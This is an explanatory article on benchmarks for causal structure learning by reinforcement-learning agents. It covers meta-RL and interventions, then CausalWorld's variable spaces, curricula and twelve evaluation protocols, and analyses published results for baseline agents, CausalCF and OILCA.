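# Benchmark environments for causal structure learning by agents: CausalWorld, Alchemy and what they measure

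## What it means for an agent to learn causal structure by acting

Causal structure learning means finding out which variables in a system affect which others, and how. Scientists do this by running controlled experiments, and toddlers do it by pressing buttons to see what happens. Artificial intelligence researchers set the same task for agents, which are programs that act in an environment, observe the results and pursue a goal. To measure how well agents do it, researchers build simulated environments in which the designers know the exact causal structure but the agent does not.

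The two best-known environments of this kind are *CausalWorld* (Ahmed, Träuble and colleagues, 2020), a robot task whose physical properties a researcher can change one at a time, and *Alchemy* (Wang, King and colleagues, 2021), a video game that draws new hidden rules for every episode. Both papers discuss causal structure, but the tasks require rather different things of an agent. Explaining the difference requires some vocabulary from two fields.

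### Reinforcement learning when the rules are hidden

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains an agent by reward. At each step, the agent takes an action, and the environment moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, define a policy as a function that gives the probability of each action in each state, and an episode as a fixed number of steps from a newly sampled starting state. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected sum of rewards over an episode, usually with later rewards discounted slightly.

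Suppose a room has two switches, A and B, and one lamp. The agent can put each switch up or down, and it earns one point for every step the lamp is on. If the agent can see the wiring, this is an easy RL problem. If the wires are hidden behind plaster, the problem becomes partially observable, because the wiring is part of the state but not of the agent's observations. The agent can no longer choose well from its current observation alone, so a good policy has to use what happened earlier.

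Now suppose that every episode takes place in a different room, with one of four wirings, all equally likely.

| Wiring | Only A up | Only B up | Both up | Both down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone controls the lamp | on | off | on | off |
| B alone controls the lamp | off | on | on | off |
| The lamp needs both | off | off | on | off |
| Either switch is enough | on | on | on | off |

An agent trained in a single room would learn a habit that suits only that room's wiring. Meta-reinforcement learning (meta-RL) trains the agent on many related tasks so that it learns each new one quickly from its own experience. The tasks are drawn from a task distribution, a family of tasks with their probabilities. Beck and colleagues distinguish a slow outer loop, which runs across tasks and shapes the agent, from a fast inner loop, in which the agent adapts to the current task. In their example, a robot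 cook trains in many kitchens, each with its own layout and with pots and spices out of sight, and can then learn how to search a new kitchen. This approach requires much more training, and the resulting agent is fitted to the kinds of kitchen it trained on.

Wang and colleagues write the difference between tasks as a parameter, Θ, which governs how states change, what the agent observes and what it earns. Each new task brings a fresh draw of Θ, and the agent never sees the value. In the lamp room Θ is the wiring. Beck and colleagues describe the same thing as a special case of partial observability, in which the identity of the task is part of the hidden state. The agent's observations then have to include its past rewards, because the rule that generates rewards is among the things it does not know. (The two groups use two common words in opposite ways. For Beck and colleagues a trial is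 the whole encounter with one task and contains several episodes, while an Alchemy episode contains several trials.)

The agent needs to carry a belief state from step to step, which is the set of hidden rules still possible given everything observed, with their probabilities. In the lamp room, each wiring starts with probability 1/4, and two experiments always suffice to identify the right one. If the agent puts up A alone and the lamp comes on, two wirings are ruled out and the other two have probability 1/2 each. Putting up B alone then shows which of them is correct.

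Whether experiments are worth making depends on the reward. If only light counts, the agent can raise both switches, which works under all four wirings, without learning anything. Suppose instead that the agent loses 0.2 points per step for each raised switch. Raising both then earns 0.6 points per step under any wiring. An agent that tries A alone, then B alone if the lamp stays dark, then both if that fails too, earns on average 0.75n − 0.65 points over n steps, compared with 0.6n for an agent that never experiments. Experimenting therefore scores higher on average only in episodes of five steps or more. When A alone lights the lamp, the best agent stops there without finding out whether B would have done as well, because the answer could not raise its score. So even a perfect score doesn't necessarily mean that the agent has worked out all the hidden rules.

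Some meta-RL problems let an agent experiment without losing reward. Beck and colleagues distinguish tasks with a period of free exploration, in which rewards do not count, from tasks in which rewards count from the first step. They note that agents learn to explore differently in the two kinds of task.

### Seeing and doing

In the theory of causation, "trying a switch" is an intervention on a structural causal model (SCM). *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) uses the standard definition of an SCM, which has four parts: background variables, whose values come from outside the model; variables inside the model; a function for each inside variable that sets its value from its direct causes and the background variables; and a probability distribution over the background variables. *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (Pearl, 2012) defines an intervention,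 written do(X = x), as replacing the function that normally sets X with the constant x and leaving the rest of the model unchanged.

Suppose a tenant in the lamp room raises both switches in the evening and lowers both in the morning. Let E be 1 in the evening and 0 in the daytime, each half of the time. If only switch A is wired to the lamp, L, the functions are A := E, B := E and L := A. An observer will find the lamp on whenever B is up, so P(L = 1 | B = 1) = 1. But an agent that raises B itself replaces B := E with B := 1 and leaves the other functions unchanged. The lamp still follows A, and A still follows the time of day, so P(L = 1 | do(B = 1)) = 1/2, the same as if the agent had left B alone.

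More watching does not help here, because the tenant only ever produces the last two columns of the table, and those columns are the same for all four wirings. If a careless tenant sometimes raised one switch without the other, watching would eventually reveal the wiring. Whether watching is enough therefore depends on what the observed people or processes do.

Observation alone can also make the worse action look better. Bareinboim and colleagues describe a clinic where patients' ages, rescaled, are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Physicians give treatment 0 to patients at 0.8 or above and treatment 1 to everyone else. Patients on treatment 0 recover if their age is below 0.4, while those on treatment 1 recover only if it is below 0.4 − Δ, for some Δ between 0 and 0.4. Treatment 0 is therefore better. But in the clinic's records, nobody on treatment 0 recovers, because only the oldest patients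 get it, while the recovery rate on treatment 1 is 0.5 − 1.25Δ. An agent that assigns treatments without regard to age finds recovery rates of 0.4 for treatment 0 and 0.4 − Δ for treatment 1. If Δ is 0.1, for example, the recovery rates for treatments 0 and 1 are 0 and 37.5 per cent in the records, but 40 and 30 per cent in the agent's experiment.

Intervening can also reveal the direction of causation. Ortega and Braun (2013), in *Generalized Thompson sampling for sequential decision-making and causal inference*, describe a device with a green light and a red one. One light influences the other, and the agent initially considers both directions equally likely. Seeing both lights on doesn't change these odds, because that observation is equally likely under either hypothesis. But if the agent turns the green light on itself and the red one then lights, the probability that green causes red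 rises from 1/2 to 3/5. Red had a 3/4 chance of lighting if green causes red and a 1/2 chance otherwise, so the new probability is (3/4) / (3/4 + 1/2) = 3/5. The agent updates only on the red light, because its own actions are not evidence about the environment.

Schulte and Poupart (2024), in *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal*, argue that the difference between observing and acting is less of a problem for an RL agent than one might think. Observing an action and taking it give different probabilities for the result when a hidden common cause, or confounder, affects both the action and the result. In their hockey example, an injured player shoots less often and also scores less often when shooting. A coach who learns from watching and does not know about the injury will misjudge the effect of a shot, but the player knows about the injury and can allow for it. Schulte and Poupart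 (2025), in *When Should Reinforcement Learning Use Causal Reasoning?*, give a more exact condition under which observed probabilities are causal. The learner must be able to carry out the policy that produced the data, because it sees everything that policy relied on. An agent exploring for itself meets this condition automatically.

An agent that learns from its own actions in CausalWorld or Alchemy gathers experimental data, even if it has no concept of an experiment. The main difficulty is therefore choosing informative actions, remembering their results and using them, rather than distinguishing causation from correlation in passively observed data.

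An agent trained passively can still learn causal structure by acting. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023) reports agents that learned only by imitating experts who first experimented and then pursued a goal. At test time, the agents applied this strategy by running their own experiments, from which they inferred and used causal links that never occurred in the training data.

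### Three abilities under one word

An agent that has "learned causal structure" may have done one of at least three things. It may have discovered hidden rules by experiment. It may have learned to exploit rules it already knows by choosing actions that suit them. Or it may have become robust, keeping a skill when properties of the environment change, such as the stiffness of a switch, the shade of a wall or the position of a lamp. An agent can do any one of these without the other two.

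*Causal Induction from Visual Observations for Goal Directed Tasks* (Nair, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that uses separate neural networks to discover causal structure and to exploit it. The task is a larger version of the lamp room. A household robot enters a new home and has to work out which switch controls which light before it can obey a request for light in the kitchen. Nair, Zhu and colleagues call the first phase causal induction and the second causal inference. The induction network takes a series of images, recorded while a fixed routine pressed the switches, and outputs a diagram of the wiring. It can't use the diagram to turn on a light, and it may fail if the camera changes or the room is repainted.

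Discovery involves both choosing experiments and interpreting them, but here the routine chose the experiments and the network only interpreted the results. *Causal Structure Learning* (2020) describes a test with the same kind of switches in which the decision maker flips them itself and infers the wiring while working toward a target pattern of lights.

The second network in Nair and colleagues' system only exploits causal structure. It picks a switch based on the current image, an image of the goal and a wiring diagram. It has no memory, so it cannot work out the wiring itself. In homes with unfamiliar wiring, the full system, which used inferred diagrams, scored close to a version given the true diagram. *A Survey on Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Zeng, Cai and colleagues, 2023) divides the field similarly, by whether a method receives its causal information in advance or has to learn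 it.

An agent with robustness alone might have trained only in rooms where switch A controls the lamp, while the height and stiffness of the switches and the colour of the walls varied at random. In an unfamiliar room, it would find A and press it. If the room were rewired so that switch B controlled the lamp, the agent would keep pressing A, even if it were given a diagram of the new wiring.

This agent exploits the causal rule that A lights the lamp only in the loose sense that an animal exploits one when it presses a lever for food. *Towards intervention-centric causal reasoning in learning agents* (2020) gives the example of a light switch, which an agent can learn to use through conditioning or by copying another agent, without any sense of what an intervention is. If that were enough for exploitation, every policy that earns reward would qualify, and the term would not distinguish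 between them. The useful test is whether the agent's actions change when the rules do. The opposite failure is also possible. An agent might identify any of the four wirings in two moves and act on the answer perfectly, but fail when the switch is replaced with a stiffer one and its gripper slips.

### Who does the intervening

The word "intervention" is similarly ambiguous, because both the agent and the experimenter can intervene. The agent might set a switch, while the experimenter might change the switch's stiffness, the colour of the wall or the wiring, and then record how the agent copes. Both fit Pearl's definition, and *Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) describes both in these terms. It treats a policy as an intervention that sets the action by a rule instead of a constant, and differences between environments, such as new goals, colours or masses,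 as interventions from outside on the process that generates the data.

An agent that flips a switch learns something about the room, whereas an experimenter who changes the room learns something about the agent, which may pass the test without running a single experiment. Both benchmarks involve both kinds of change. In CausalWorld, the agent can also change the environment's variables, and in Alchemy, each new set of hidden rules is a change from outside. But CausalWorld mainly tests robustness to changes the experimenter makes to the environment, while Alchemy mainly tests discovery and exploitation through the agent's own actions within an episode.

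## CausalWorld: a robot task whose physical properties can be changed one at a time

In CausalWorld, a simulated robot with three fingers moves toy blocks until they fill a target shape. Researchers can change the mass of the blocks, the friction of the floor, the strength of gravity and many other properties, one at a time or all together. Ahmed and colleagues built it because earlier benchmarks gave them no way to tell how similar two tasks were. Opening a door and opening a drawer are related, but it is unclear how much causal structure they share, so if a robot trained on doors fails on drawers, the failure is hard to interpret. In CausalWorld, researchers know which variables differ between two environments and by how much.

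The design had to meet seven requirements. The tasks had to vary enough to make transfer between them difficult. Researchers had to be able to change each property separately, and to turn any environment into any other by gradual steps. The environments had to share some causal structure, so that what an agent learned in one could help it in another, and a single measure of success had to cover them all. Separate distributions of environments for training and testing had to be easy to define. Finally, the simulation needed a real-world counterpart. As Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge, this last requirement partly conflicts with the freedom to change any property, because some changes, such as reducing gravity, are possible only in simulation.

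### The robot and what it observes

CausalWorld simulates the TriFinger, an open-source robot that a laboratory can build for about $5,000. The robot has three fingers with three joints each, according to *Getting Started*, a page of CausalWorld's documentation. The Bullet physics engine calculates how the simulated fingers and blocks move.

An action is therefore a list of nine numbers. Depending on the control mode, these are target angles for the joints, torques for the joints' motors or target positions for the fingertips. Each mode also has a version in which the numbers are changes from the current values. According to CausalWorld's *Envs* reference page, the low-level controller runs 250 times a second, and by default the agent chooses a new action every ten controller steps. An episode lasts ten seconds per block, so a task with one block gives the agent 250 actions.

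The agent can observe the scene in two ways. In structured mode, it receives a list of measurements, which CausalWorld's *Task distributions* page describes in full. The first 28 numbers are the time left, the angles and velocities of the nine joints, and the positions of the three fingertips. Each block adds 17 more, for its type, size, position, orientation, velocity and rotation. Each piece of the goal shape and each fixed obstacle adds 11. A task with one block, one goal piece and no obstacle therefore gives the agent 56 numbers at every step. In pixel mode, the agent receives six colour images of 128 by 128 pixels. Three show the arena from cameras around the robot, and three show the goal shape from the same angles.

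Neither mode includes the mass of the blocks, the friction of the floor or the strength of gravity. A heavy block looks the same as a light one until a finger pushes it. Colours appear only in the images, so changing the floor's colour cannot affect an agent that works from the structured measurements.

### Eight kinds of goal

A task generator is a program that produces goal shapes of one kind, along with a starting layout. CausalWorld comes with eight.

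| Task generator | What the robot has to do |
|---|---|
| Pushing | Push one block across the floor to a given position and orientation |
| Picking | Lift one block and hold it at a given height |
| Pick and Place | Move one block to a goal on the far side of a fixed barrier |
| Stacking2 | Stack two blocks in a given place |
| Towers | Stack a variable number of blocks exactly above one another |
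| Stacked Blocks | Build a wall-like structure, which small errors can make unstable |
| Creative Stacked Blocks | Build a structure when the goal shows only its bottom and top layers |
| General | Rebuild the arrangement that some blocks reached after falling to the floor |

(There is also a starter exercise, Reaching, in which the fingertips have to touch three points in space. It has no goal shape to fill.)

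In all eight tasks, success is the fraction of the goal shape's volume that the blocks fill, from 0 to 1. The same score can mean different things in different tasks. A robot that fills the lower half of a two-block stack scores 0.5 without having stacked anything, whereas 0.5 in a single-block task means that the block is roughly in the right place. The score is also fairly sensitive to position. A cube 6.5 centimetres wide that is placed one centimetre too far to one side fills 5.5/6.5, or about 85 per cent, of a goal of the same size. The optional all-or-nothing reward would then be 0, because it is 1 only when the blocks fill more than 90 per cent of the goal.

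The filled fraction gives an untrained agent very little to learn from. In the default Pushing task, according to CausalWorld's *Task Generators* page, the block starts 16 centimetres from the goal. A 6.5-centimetre block has to travel 9.5 centimetres before any part of it enters the goal and the fraction rises above zero. Researchers can therefore add a dense reward, which gives the agent credit for progress along the way. For Pushing, Ahmed and colleagues set this reward at 750 times how much closer the fingertips have moved to the block since the last step, plus 250 times how much closer the block has moved to the goal. They trained their baseline agents with dense rewards but scored the trained agents on the filled fraction alone.

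### Changing a variable from outside

Researchers can change CausalWorld's exposed variables, which include gravity; the floor's friction and colour; the masses and colours of the robot's links; the angles of its joints; each block's size, mass, colour, position and orientation; and the goal shape. A program can read their current values at any time and set any of them with the `do_intervention` command. A single call can change several variables, for example making the floor white and the blocks 6.5 centimetres wide. The command returns a new observation and a signal that shows whether the change was valid. The program can make changes between episodes or during one, so a block's mass can double while the robot is pushing it.

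The command's name refers to Pearl's do-operator, and Ahmed and colleagues describe the environment as a structural causal model. In their diagram, a block's position at the next time step depends on its current position, its mass, and the torques and positions of the fingers, among other things. The robot changes the block's position through these relations when it pushes the block, whereas a researcher can set the position directly, without any finger touching the block. Block mass has no causes within the diagram, so an intervention on it just fixes its value, and the block responds to the next push as a heavier or lighter block would.

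Interventions that set block positions directly can solve the tasks without any useful work from the robot. One of CausalWorld's tutorials retrieves a partial solution, moves the blocks there by intervention and then checks how much of the goal they fill. A researcher who wants an agent to make its own interventions must therefore restrict which variables the agent can set.

How the agent should respond to a change depends on which variable changed. Ahmed and colleagues count an agent as generalizing well if it performs equally well after an intervention. If someone repaints a block, the agent can do this by acting as before. If someone makes the block heavier, the agent will usually have to act differently to get the same result. If someone moves the goal, the reward changes, so the old behaviour may no longer be rewarded.

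### Space A and space B

A learning experiment in CausalWorld has an allowed training space, the set of values that the variables may take during training, and an evaluation space, the set they may take during testing. In most RL benchmarks, the two spaces are identical, and only the positions of the robot and the objects vary between episodes. In CausalWorld, researchers can make the two spaces overlap partly or not at all.

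To make this easier, CausalWorld has two preset ranges for each variable, space A for training and space B for testing outside the training range. The ranges meet at a boundary but do not otherwise overlap. Ahmed and colleagues give these, among others (lengths are in metres, masses in kilograms and gravity in metres per second squared):

| Variable | Space A | Space B |
|---|---|---|
| Block mass | 0.015 to 0.045 | 0.045 to 0.1 |
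| Block size, each side | 0.055 to 0.075 | 0.075 to 0.095 |
| Block's distance from the centre | 0 to 0.11 | 0.11 to 0.15 |
| Floor friction | 0.3 to 0.6 | 0.6 to 0.8 |
| Gravity | −10 to −7 | −7 to −4 |
| Mass of the robot's links | 0.015 to 0.045 | 0.045 to 0.1 |
| Colours, each channel | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 1 |
| Goal height in Picking | 0.08 to 0.20 | 0.20 to 0.25 |

The default block in Pushing has a mass of 0.02, and the default gravity in CausalWorld's source code is −9.81, the value on Earth. Both fall within space A. Compared with space A, space B has heavier and larger blocks, brighter colours, a floor with more grip and weaker gravity. These differences do not all make the task harder, since weaker gravity makes a block easier to lift.

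Each variable has one range in space A and another in space B, and researchers can choose between them separately for each variable. If Aᵢ and Bᵢ are the ranges for variable i, the full training space is A₁ × A₂ × … × Aₙ, where each variable can take any value in its A range. Researchers can test an agent with every variable outside its training range by replacing every Aᵢ with Bᵢ, or with only one variable outside its range by replacing just that variable's Aᵢ.

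A researcher can also have the program check each intervention against the permitted space. If training is restricted to space A and an intervention sets the block's mass to 0.08, the program flags the change as invalid and records it. Each task generator also has its own limits. The pushing generator, for example, blocks any intervention that would lift the goal off the floor, because the task would no longer be a pushing task.

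### Intervention actors and curricula

During training, small programs called intervention actors control what changes. At each time step, an actor receives the current values of the exposed variables and can return new values for some of them. CausalWorld's *Intervention Actors* page lists several ready-made ones. Separate actors set new goals, move the robot's joints, move or turn the blocks, change the robot's colours, and change physical properties such as friction and mass for a chosen part of the environment. Another randomly changes everything except the joint positions. Researchers can also write their own, such as an actor that makes the blocks slightly heavier each time the agent succeeds.

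A curriculum is a list of intervention actors with a timetable for each. CausalWorld's *Curriculum* page defines a timetable with four numbers: the first and last episodes in which the actor is active, how often it intervenes, and the time step at which it intervenes. For example, a researcher could give the goal actor the timetable (0, 1000000, 1, 0) and a floor-friction actor (50000, 1000000, 10, 100). The agent would then face a new goal at the start of every episode. From episode 50,000, the floor's friction would also change in every tenth episode, at step 100, which is four seconds in at the default speed.

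The simplest of the demanding curricula resamples every variable from space A at the start of each episode. This is domain randomization, which means varying many properties of the environment at random during training so that the policy works across them. Ahmed and colleagues hope this will help agents distinguish accidental correlations from causal relations. For example, if all the heavy blocks in training happened to be dark, an agent that learned from images might learn to push dark blocks harder. When colour and mass vary independently, colour no longer predicts how hard to push, but mass still affects how a block moves.

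### The twelve evaluation protocols

An evaluation protocol is a fixed rule for which variables change at test time and which space their values come from, similar to a curriculum in training. Ahmed and colleagues define twelve such protocols.

| Protocol | Variables that change | Space |
|---|---|---|
| P0 | None | Default values |
| P1 | Block mass | A |
| P2 | Block mass | B |
| P3 | Block size | A |
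| P4 | Block pose | A |
| P5 | Goal pose | A |
| P6 | Block pose and goal pose | B |
| P7 | Block pose, goal pose and block mass | A |
| P8 | Block pose, goal pose and block mass | B |
| P9 | Block pose, goal pose, block mass and floor friction | B |
| P10 | All variables | A |
| P11 | All variables | B |

"Pose" means position and orientation together. Each protocol runs for 200 episodes and draws new values at the start of each one, while all the other variables keep their defaults. The agent's score is the filled fraction of the goal at the last time step, averaged over the episodes. It therefore earns no credit for moving a block into place and then knocking it out again. (For Stacking2, the published results cover only eleven protocols, because there is none for block size.)

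P1 and P2 differ only in the space that the mass comes from. P7 and P8 differ in the same way for three variables, and P10 and P11 for all of them. P9 adds floor friction to P8, so a gap between those two scores is probably due to friction. A low score on P6 could be due to either the block's starting pose or the goal's pose, because P6 takes both from space B and no protocol takes just one of them from there. Gravity and colour vary only in P10 and P11, where all the other variables change too.

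### One agent, tested on mass and then on everything

Suppose a researcher trains an agent on Pushing, drawing every variable from space A at the start of each episode, and then tests it on P2, in which only the block's mass comes from space B. Every P2 episode has the same starting position for the block, the same goal position, and default values for friction and gravity. CausalWorld's tutorial *Evaluation Protocols* describes such episodes as counterfactual versions of one another, because only the mass differs. If the agent succeeds with a 50-gram block and fails with a 90-gram one, the extra mass must be the reason, provided that the agent's choices have no random element.

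The score on P2 is hard to interpret without the score on P1. Both vary only the mass, but P1 keeps it within the range that the agent trained on, while P2 goes outside it. The difference between the two scores therefore shows how much performance changes when the mass leaves that range. Comparing P2 with P0 would be less informative because the mass never varies in P0, so a gap could mean that the agent handles any change in mass badly, even one within the training range.

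P1 and P2 measure this drop in performance only at the default values of the other variables. An agent might cope with heavy blocks on the default floor but fail with them on a floor with more grip. A researcher could test this by drawing mass from B while all the other variables vary within A, and comparing the result with P10.

Next, the researcher runs P11, in which every property comes from space B, and again compares the result with P10, in which every property varies within space A. The difference shows how much the agent's performance drops when all the properties leave their training ranges at once, but not which property caused the drop.

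Imagine that the agent scores 0.9 on P1, 0.7 on P2, 0.8 on P10 and 0.3 on P11 (these numbers are invented). Unfamiliar masses cost it 0.2, and a wholly unfamiliar environment costs it 0.5. It is tempting to conclude that the other variables account for the remaining 0.3, but that would be right only if the effects of the variables simply added up. They do not, because a block's weight is its mass multiplied by the strength of gravity:

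| Test | Block mass (kg) | Gravity (m/s²) | Block weight (newtons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| P10, everything from A | 0.015 to 0.045 | 7 to 10 | 0.11 to 0.45 |
| P2, only mass from B | 0.045 to 0.1 | 9.81 | 0.44 to 0.98 |
| P11, everything from B | 0.045 to 0.1 | 4 to 7 | 0.18 to 0.70 |

The average block weighs about 0.71 newtons in P2 but only 0.40 in P11, where weaker gravity offsets part of the effect of mass. Many of the blocks in P11 are no heavier to lift than those the agent handled in training, although their greater mass still makes them harder to speed up and slow down. An agent could therefore lose fewer points to heavy blocks in P11 than in P2, and fail in P11 mostly because of some other change, such as a more distant starting position.

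To separate these effects, the researcher would need a protocol that varies gravity alone and another that varies gravity and mass together. Neither is among the twelve, but both are easy to write with the generator described in CausalWorld's code reference, also titled *Evaluation Protocols*. The generator takes variable names and a choice of space A, space B or both, and samples values uniformly. The fourteen variables in the paper's main list of ranges already allow 2¹⁴, or 16,384, ways of assigning each variable to A or B, so any fixed set of protocols can cover only a small part of the possibilities.

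### What the agent does not have to do

CausalWorld scores an agent only on the fraction of the goal that is filled, so the agent never has to report a causal graph, name the variable that changed or estimate its new value. Ahmed and colleagues hope that researchers will also use CausalWorld to test methods that infer the underlying causal model, and the simulator can supply the true value of every exposed variable for comparison. But that would be a separate experiment with its own measure of success, and none of the twelve protocols includes one.

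CausalWorld allows an agent to intervene on the environment's properties within an episode, but the agents in the published baselines controlled only the robot's fingers. The training curriculum and the test protocol determined any changes to those properties. An agent could still nudge a block to judge its mass before pushing it properly, but it could earn the same score by pushing in a way that works for any mass.

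## What CausalWorld results show about generalization

To find out which CausalWorld tasks were feasible, Ahmed and colleagues trained 180 agents. They used four tasks (Pushing, Picking, Pick and Place, and Stacking2) and three standard algorithms: Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), Soft Actor-Critic (SAC) and Twin Delayed DDPG (TD3). All three are model-free, which means that they improve a policy from experience without learning to predict what the environment will do next. Each algorithm trained on each task under three curricula:

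- Curriculum 0 repeats the default task, with no changes between episodes.
- Curriculum 1 draws a new goal position and orientation from space A for every episode.
- Curriculum 2 draws every variable from space A for every episode, which is full domain randomization.

Training also depends on chance, so Ahmed and colleagues repeated each combination with five random seeds, giving 4 × 3 × 3 × 5 = 180 agents. PPO agents trained for up to 100 million time steps, and SAC and TD3 agents for 10 million. Every policy was a neural network with two layers of 256 units. Each agent then went through the evaluation protocols.

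### What the agents learned

None of the agents succeeded when their only reward was the fraction of the goal they filled. With dense rewards and enough experience, they learned all three single-block tasks, but none learned to stack two blocks. Their scores on Stacking2 stayed below 0.5 because they learned only to push the lower block into place.

On the Pushing task, agents handled changes in the factors that had varied during training. Agents trained only on the default task did well on it (P0) but poorly when the goal moved (P5). Agents trained with a new goal in every episode handled new goals well and otherwise scored about the same as the first group.

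In one apparent exception, agents trained on the default task also coped with new starting positions for the block (P4), although the block had started every training episode in the same place. Ahmed and colleagues point out that these agents had pushed the block all over the arena while exploring, so they had already encountered it in many positions during training.

None of this requires the agent to know any causal structure. The goal's position is part of the observation, so the agent can learn which movements suit each goal by practising with many goals.

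Agents trained on curriculum 2 learned almost nothing, although it varied everything and so should have produced the most robust agents. Their training curves stayed nearly flat even after 100 million steps, so their low scores on the protocols don't measure how a learned skill transfers.

### Why full randomization failed

Ahmed and colleagues suggest two explanations. The agents may have needed more training, or perhaps no single strategy works for all values of the variables, some of which the agents could not observe.

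Later experiments make the first explanation plausible. In *Causal Counterfactuals for Improving the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning*, He, Gajcin and Dusparic (2023) trained SAC on Pushing. On the default task, it filled more than 0.9 of the goal after about 1.5 million steps. With a new goal in every episode, it reached only about 0.8 after 7 million steps. Randomizing one variable, which the agent could see, therefore led to a worse result even with more than four times as much training. Curriculum 2 randomizes that variable and all the others, so 10 million steps may well be far too few, and perhaps 100 million as well.

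The second explanation can apply only to hidden variables, such as mass and friction, because an agent can adjust to a goal or a block size that it observes. In *Exploring CausalWorld*, Xinrui Wang (2024) varied only one hidden variable, the block's mass, from 0.015 to 0.5 kilograms. This is a 33-fold range, compared with a threefold range in space A. SAC agents could learn to push the blocks without observing the mass, so a hidden mass alone does not seem to rule out one strategy for pushing them all. Wang also found that adding the hidden variables to the agents' observations could make performance worse. It should have helped if missing information had been the main obstacle. But neither experiment varied everything at once. A direct test would repeat curriculum 2 and give the agent the hidden values.

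Wang's main experiments suggest a third possibility, that the agents needed an easier start. An untrained robot has hardly any successes to learn from, and randomization leaves it with even fewer. Wang compared training from scratch with two alternatives. In fine-tuning, the agent trains first on a version of the task with fixed values, then on the randomized version. A staged curriculum makes the same transition within a single training run, sometimes through an intermediate stage.

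The best remedy depended on what varied. For blocks of random size, a two-stage curriculum worked best if the switch came neither too early nor too late. For random goals, fine-tuning was better. For random mass, a two-stage curriculum again worked best, but with the switch made before the agent had mastered the first stage. Fine-tuning the whole network did particularly badly with random mass. SAC trains a second network to estimate future reward, and Wang suggests that estimates learned with one mass were wrong for blocks that looked identical but had a different mass.

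Wang tested the best agents over 100 episodes each, including tests in which the ranges for size, goal and mass were about 67, 13 and 21 per cent wider than in training. With a few exceptions, the agents that had earned the most reward in training also scored best in these tests. The gains came from the order of training and do not show causal learning. They did not come from a wider range of training conditions, because the agents trained from scratch faced the full range from the beginning.

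### A policy without memory

The baseline agents' networks received one observation at a time and stored nothing between observations. This design seems to limit what can be concluded from their failure.

Suppose the robot gives a 45-gram block a push suited to a 15-gram one, and the block stops short and lies still beside the finger. A 15-gram block in the same position would produce the same observation, so the network assigns the same probabilities to its next action in both cases. It can react while a block is moving too slowly, because the observation includes velocities. But it has no memory of earlier pushes, so it cannot maintain a belief state, which here would be an estimate of the mass built up over the episode.

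An agent with memory could use its first push to estimate a block's mass and then adapt, so it would not need one strategy for all masses. The baseline agents' failure under curriculum 2 is therefore little evidence of how agents with memory would perform. Because the baseline agents had no memory, any robustness they had came from training, not from anything they discovered about the particular block in front of them.

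Causal Curiosity, a 2021 method that Sontakke and colleagues tested in CausalWorld, comes closer to discovery. As He and colleagues describe it, the robot first learns a set of movements, each of which reveals one causal factor. In a new environment, it performs these movements, sorts the results into clusters and adds the clustering outcome to the policy's observations, which gives the policy some information about the environment's hidden properties.

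### CausalCF: adding counterfactual predictions

He and colleagues developed a successor called CausalCF, which adds counterfactuals, or predictions of what would have happened if something had been different. A prediction network receives 30 time steps of behaviour from a trained agent, then the starting scene with a changed goal, and has to predict what the robot and the block will do. The block's mass and the goal also change across rounds of this training. In the process, the network computes a list of numbers, which He and colleagues call a causal representation and attach to every observation the SAC agent receives. In the full version, they also retrain the prediction network every 500,000 steps.

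On Pushing, CausalCF matched the training score of an agent that practised only the default task, even though CausalCF faced a new goal in every episode. It did as well as or better than every other version in 10 of the 12 protocols. A new agent then learned Picking using the representation learned on Pushing. By the end of training, this agent filled more than 0.9 of the goal, compared with about 0.8 for an agent without the representation. It did as well as or better than that agent in 8 of the 12 protocols and worse in the other 4.

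A wider range of goals cannot explain these gains, because the most important control agent also trained with a new goal in every episode. However, unlike the control, the prediction network had the advantages of learning from a skilled agent and encountering blocks of different masses.

It is also unclear what the agent could learn from the representation. From He and colleagues' description, the representation appears to stay fixed until the prediction network is retrained. If so, the agent receives the same numbers whether the current block is light or heavy. A constant input to a neural network only shifts the thresholds of its first layer, which ordinary training can adjust anyway, so it might speed up learning but carries no information about the current block. He and colleagues did not test an agent given an equally long list of random numbers instead, which would be an obvious check.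 The results therefore do not show that the agent learned or used causal structure.

### OILCA: generating more expert examples

*Offline Imitation Learning with Variational Counterfactual Reasoning* (Sun, He and colleagues, 2023) used CausalWorld to study offline imitation, in which an agent learns from recorded behaviour without acting or receiving rewards. For each task, Sun and colleagues recorded 600 episodes, of which only 11 to 15 counted as expert demonstrations. While recording, they varied the colour and friction of the stage and the friction of the floor. They trained on space A and tested on space B.

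The OILCA method generates additional expert examples. One network uses the recorded data to infer a hidden variable that represents the unobserved influences on what happens next. OILCA combines sampled values of this variable with states and actions from the ordinary recordings to produce new states. A policy trained on the real demonstrations then supplies the action an expert would probably take in each new state.

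Sun and colleagues added these examples to an existing imitation method, discriminator-weighted behavioural cloning (DWBC), so comparing OILCA with DWBC shows what the examples contribute. OILCA earned more reward than DWBC on all nine tasks in space B, including 405 against 298 on Pushing, but it was also ahead in space A. The table gives the average reward per episode for four of the tasks, with percentage losses calculated from Sun and colleagues' figures.

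| Task | DWBC, A | DWBC, B | Loss | OILCA, A | OILCA, B | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing | 436 | 298 | 32% | 580 | 405 | 30% |
| Picking | 479 | 366 | 24% | 648 | 491 | 24% |
| Stacking2 | 632 | 481 | 24% | 920 | 832 | 10% |
| General | 786 | 586 | 25% | 964 | 891 | 8% |

Averaged over all nine tasks, DWBC lost 22 per cent of its reward in unfamiliar conditions and OILCA lost 15 per cent. These percentages are rough, because a reward of zero does not mark the worst possible performance. OILCA lost a smaller share than DWBC on some tasks. On Pushing and Picking, it earned more reward than DWBC in both familiar and unfamiliar conditions, but lost about as large a share in the unfamiliar ones.

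Most of the evidence suggests that OILCA works by widening the training data. Scores in space B rose when Sun and colleagues varied more properties while recording. On Pushing, the score rose from 389 with one varied property to 429 with five, and adding block mass gave the largest single increase. Sun and colleagues attribute these gains to the greater variety of training conditions. On another benchmark, real expert demonstrations usually worked slightly better than the same number of generated ones, as one would expect if the generated examples were a substitute for more data.

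There is also some evidence of causal learning, but it comes from a simple navigation task, where OILCA recovered the true hidden variable up to rotation and a change of sign. Sun and colleagues did not repeat this check in CausalWorld. They also acknowledge that they have no theoretical explanation for why counterfactual examples should help more than other generated data.

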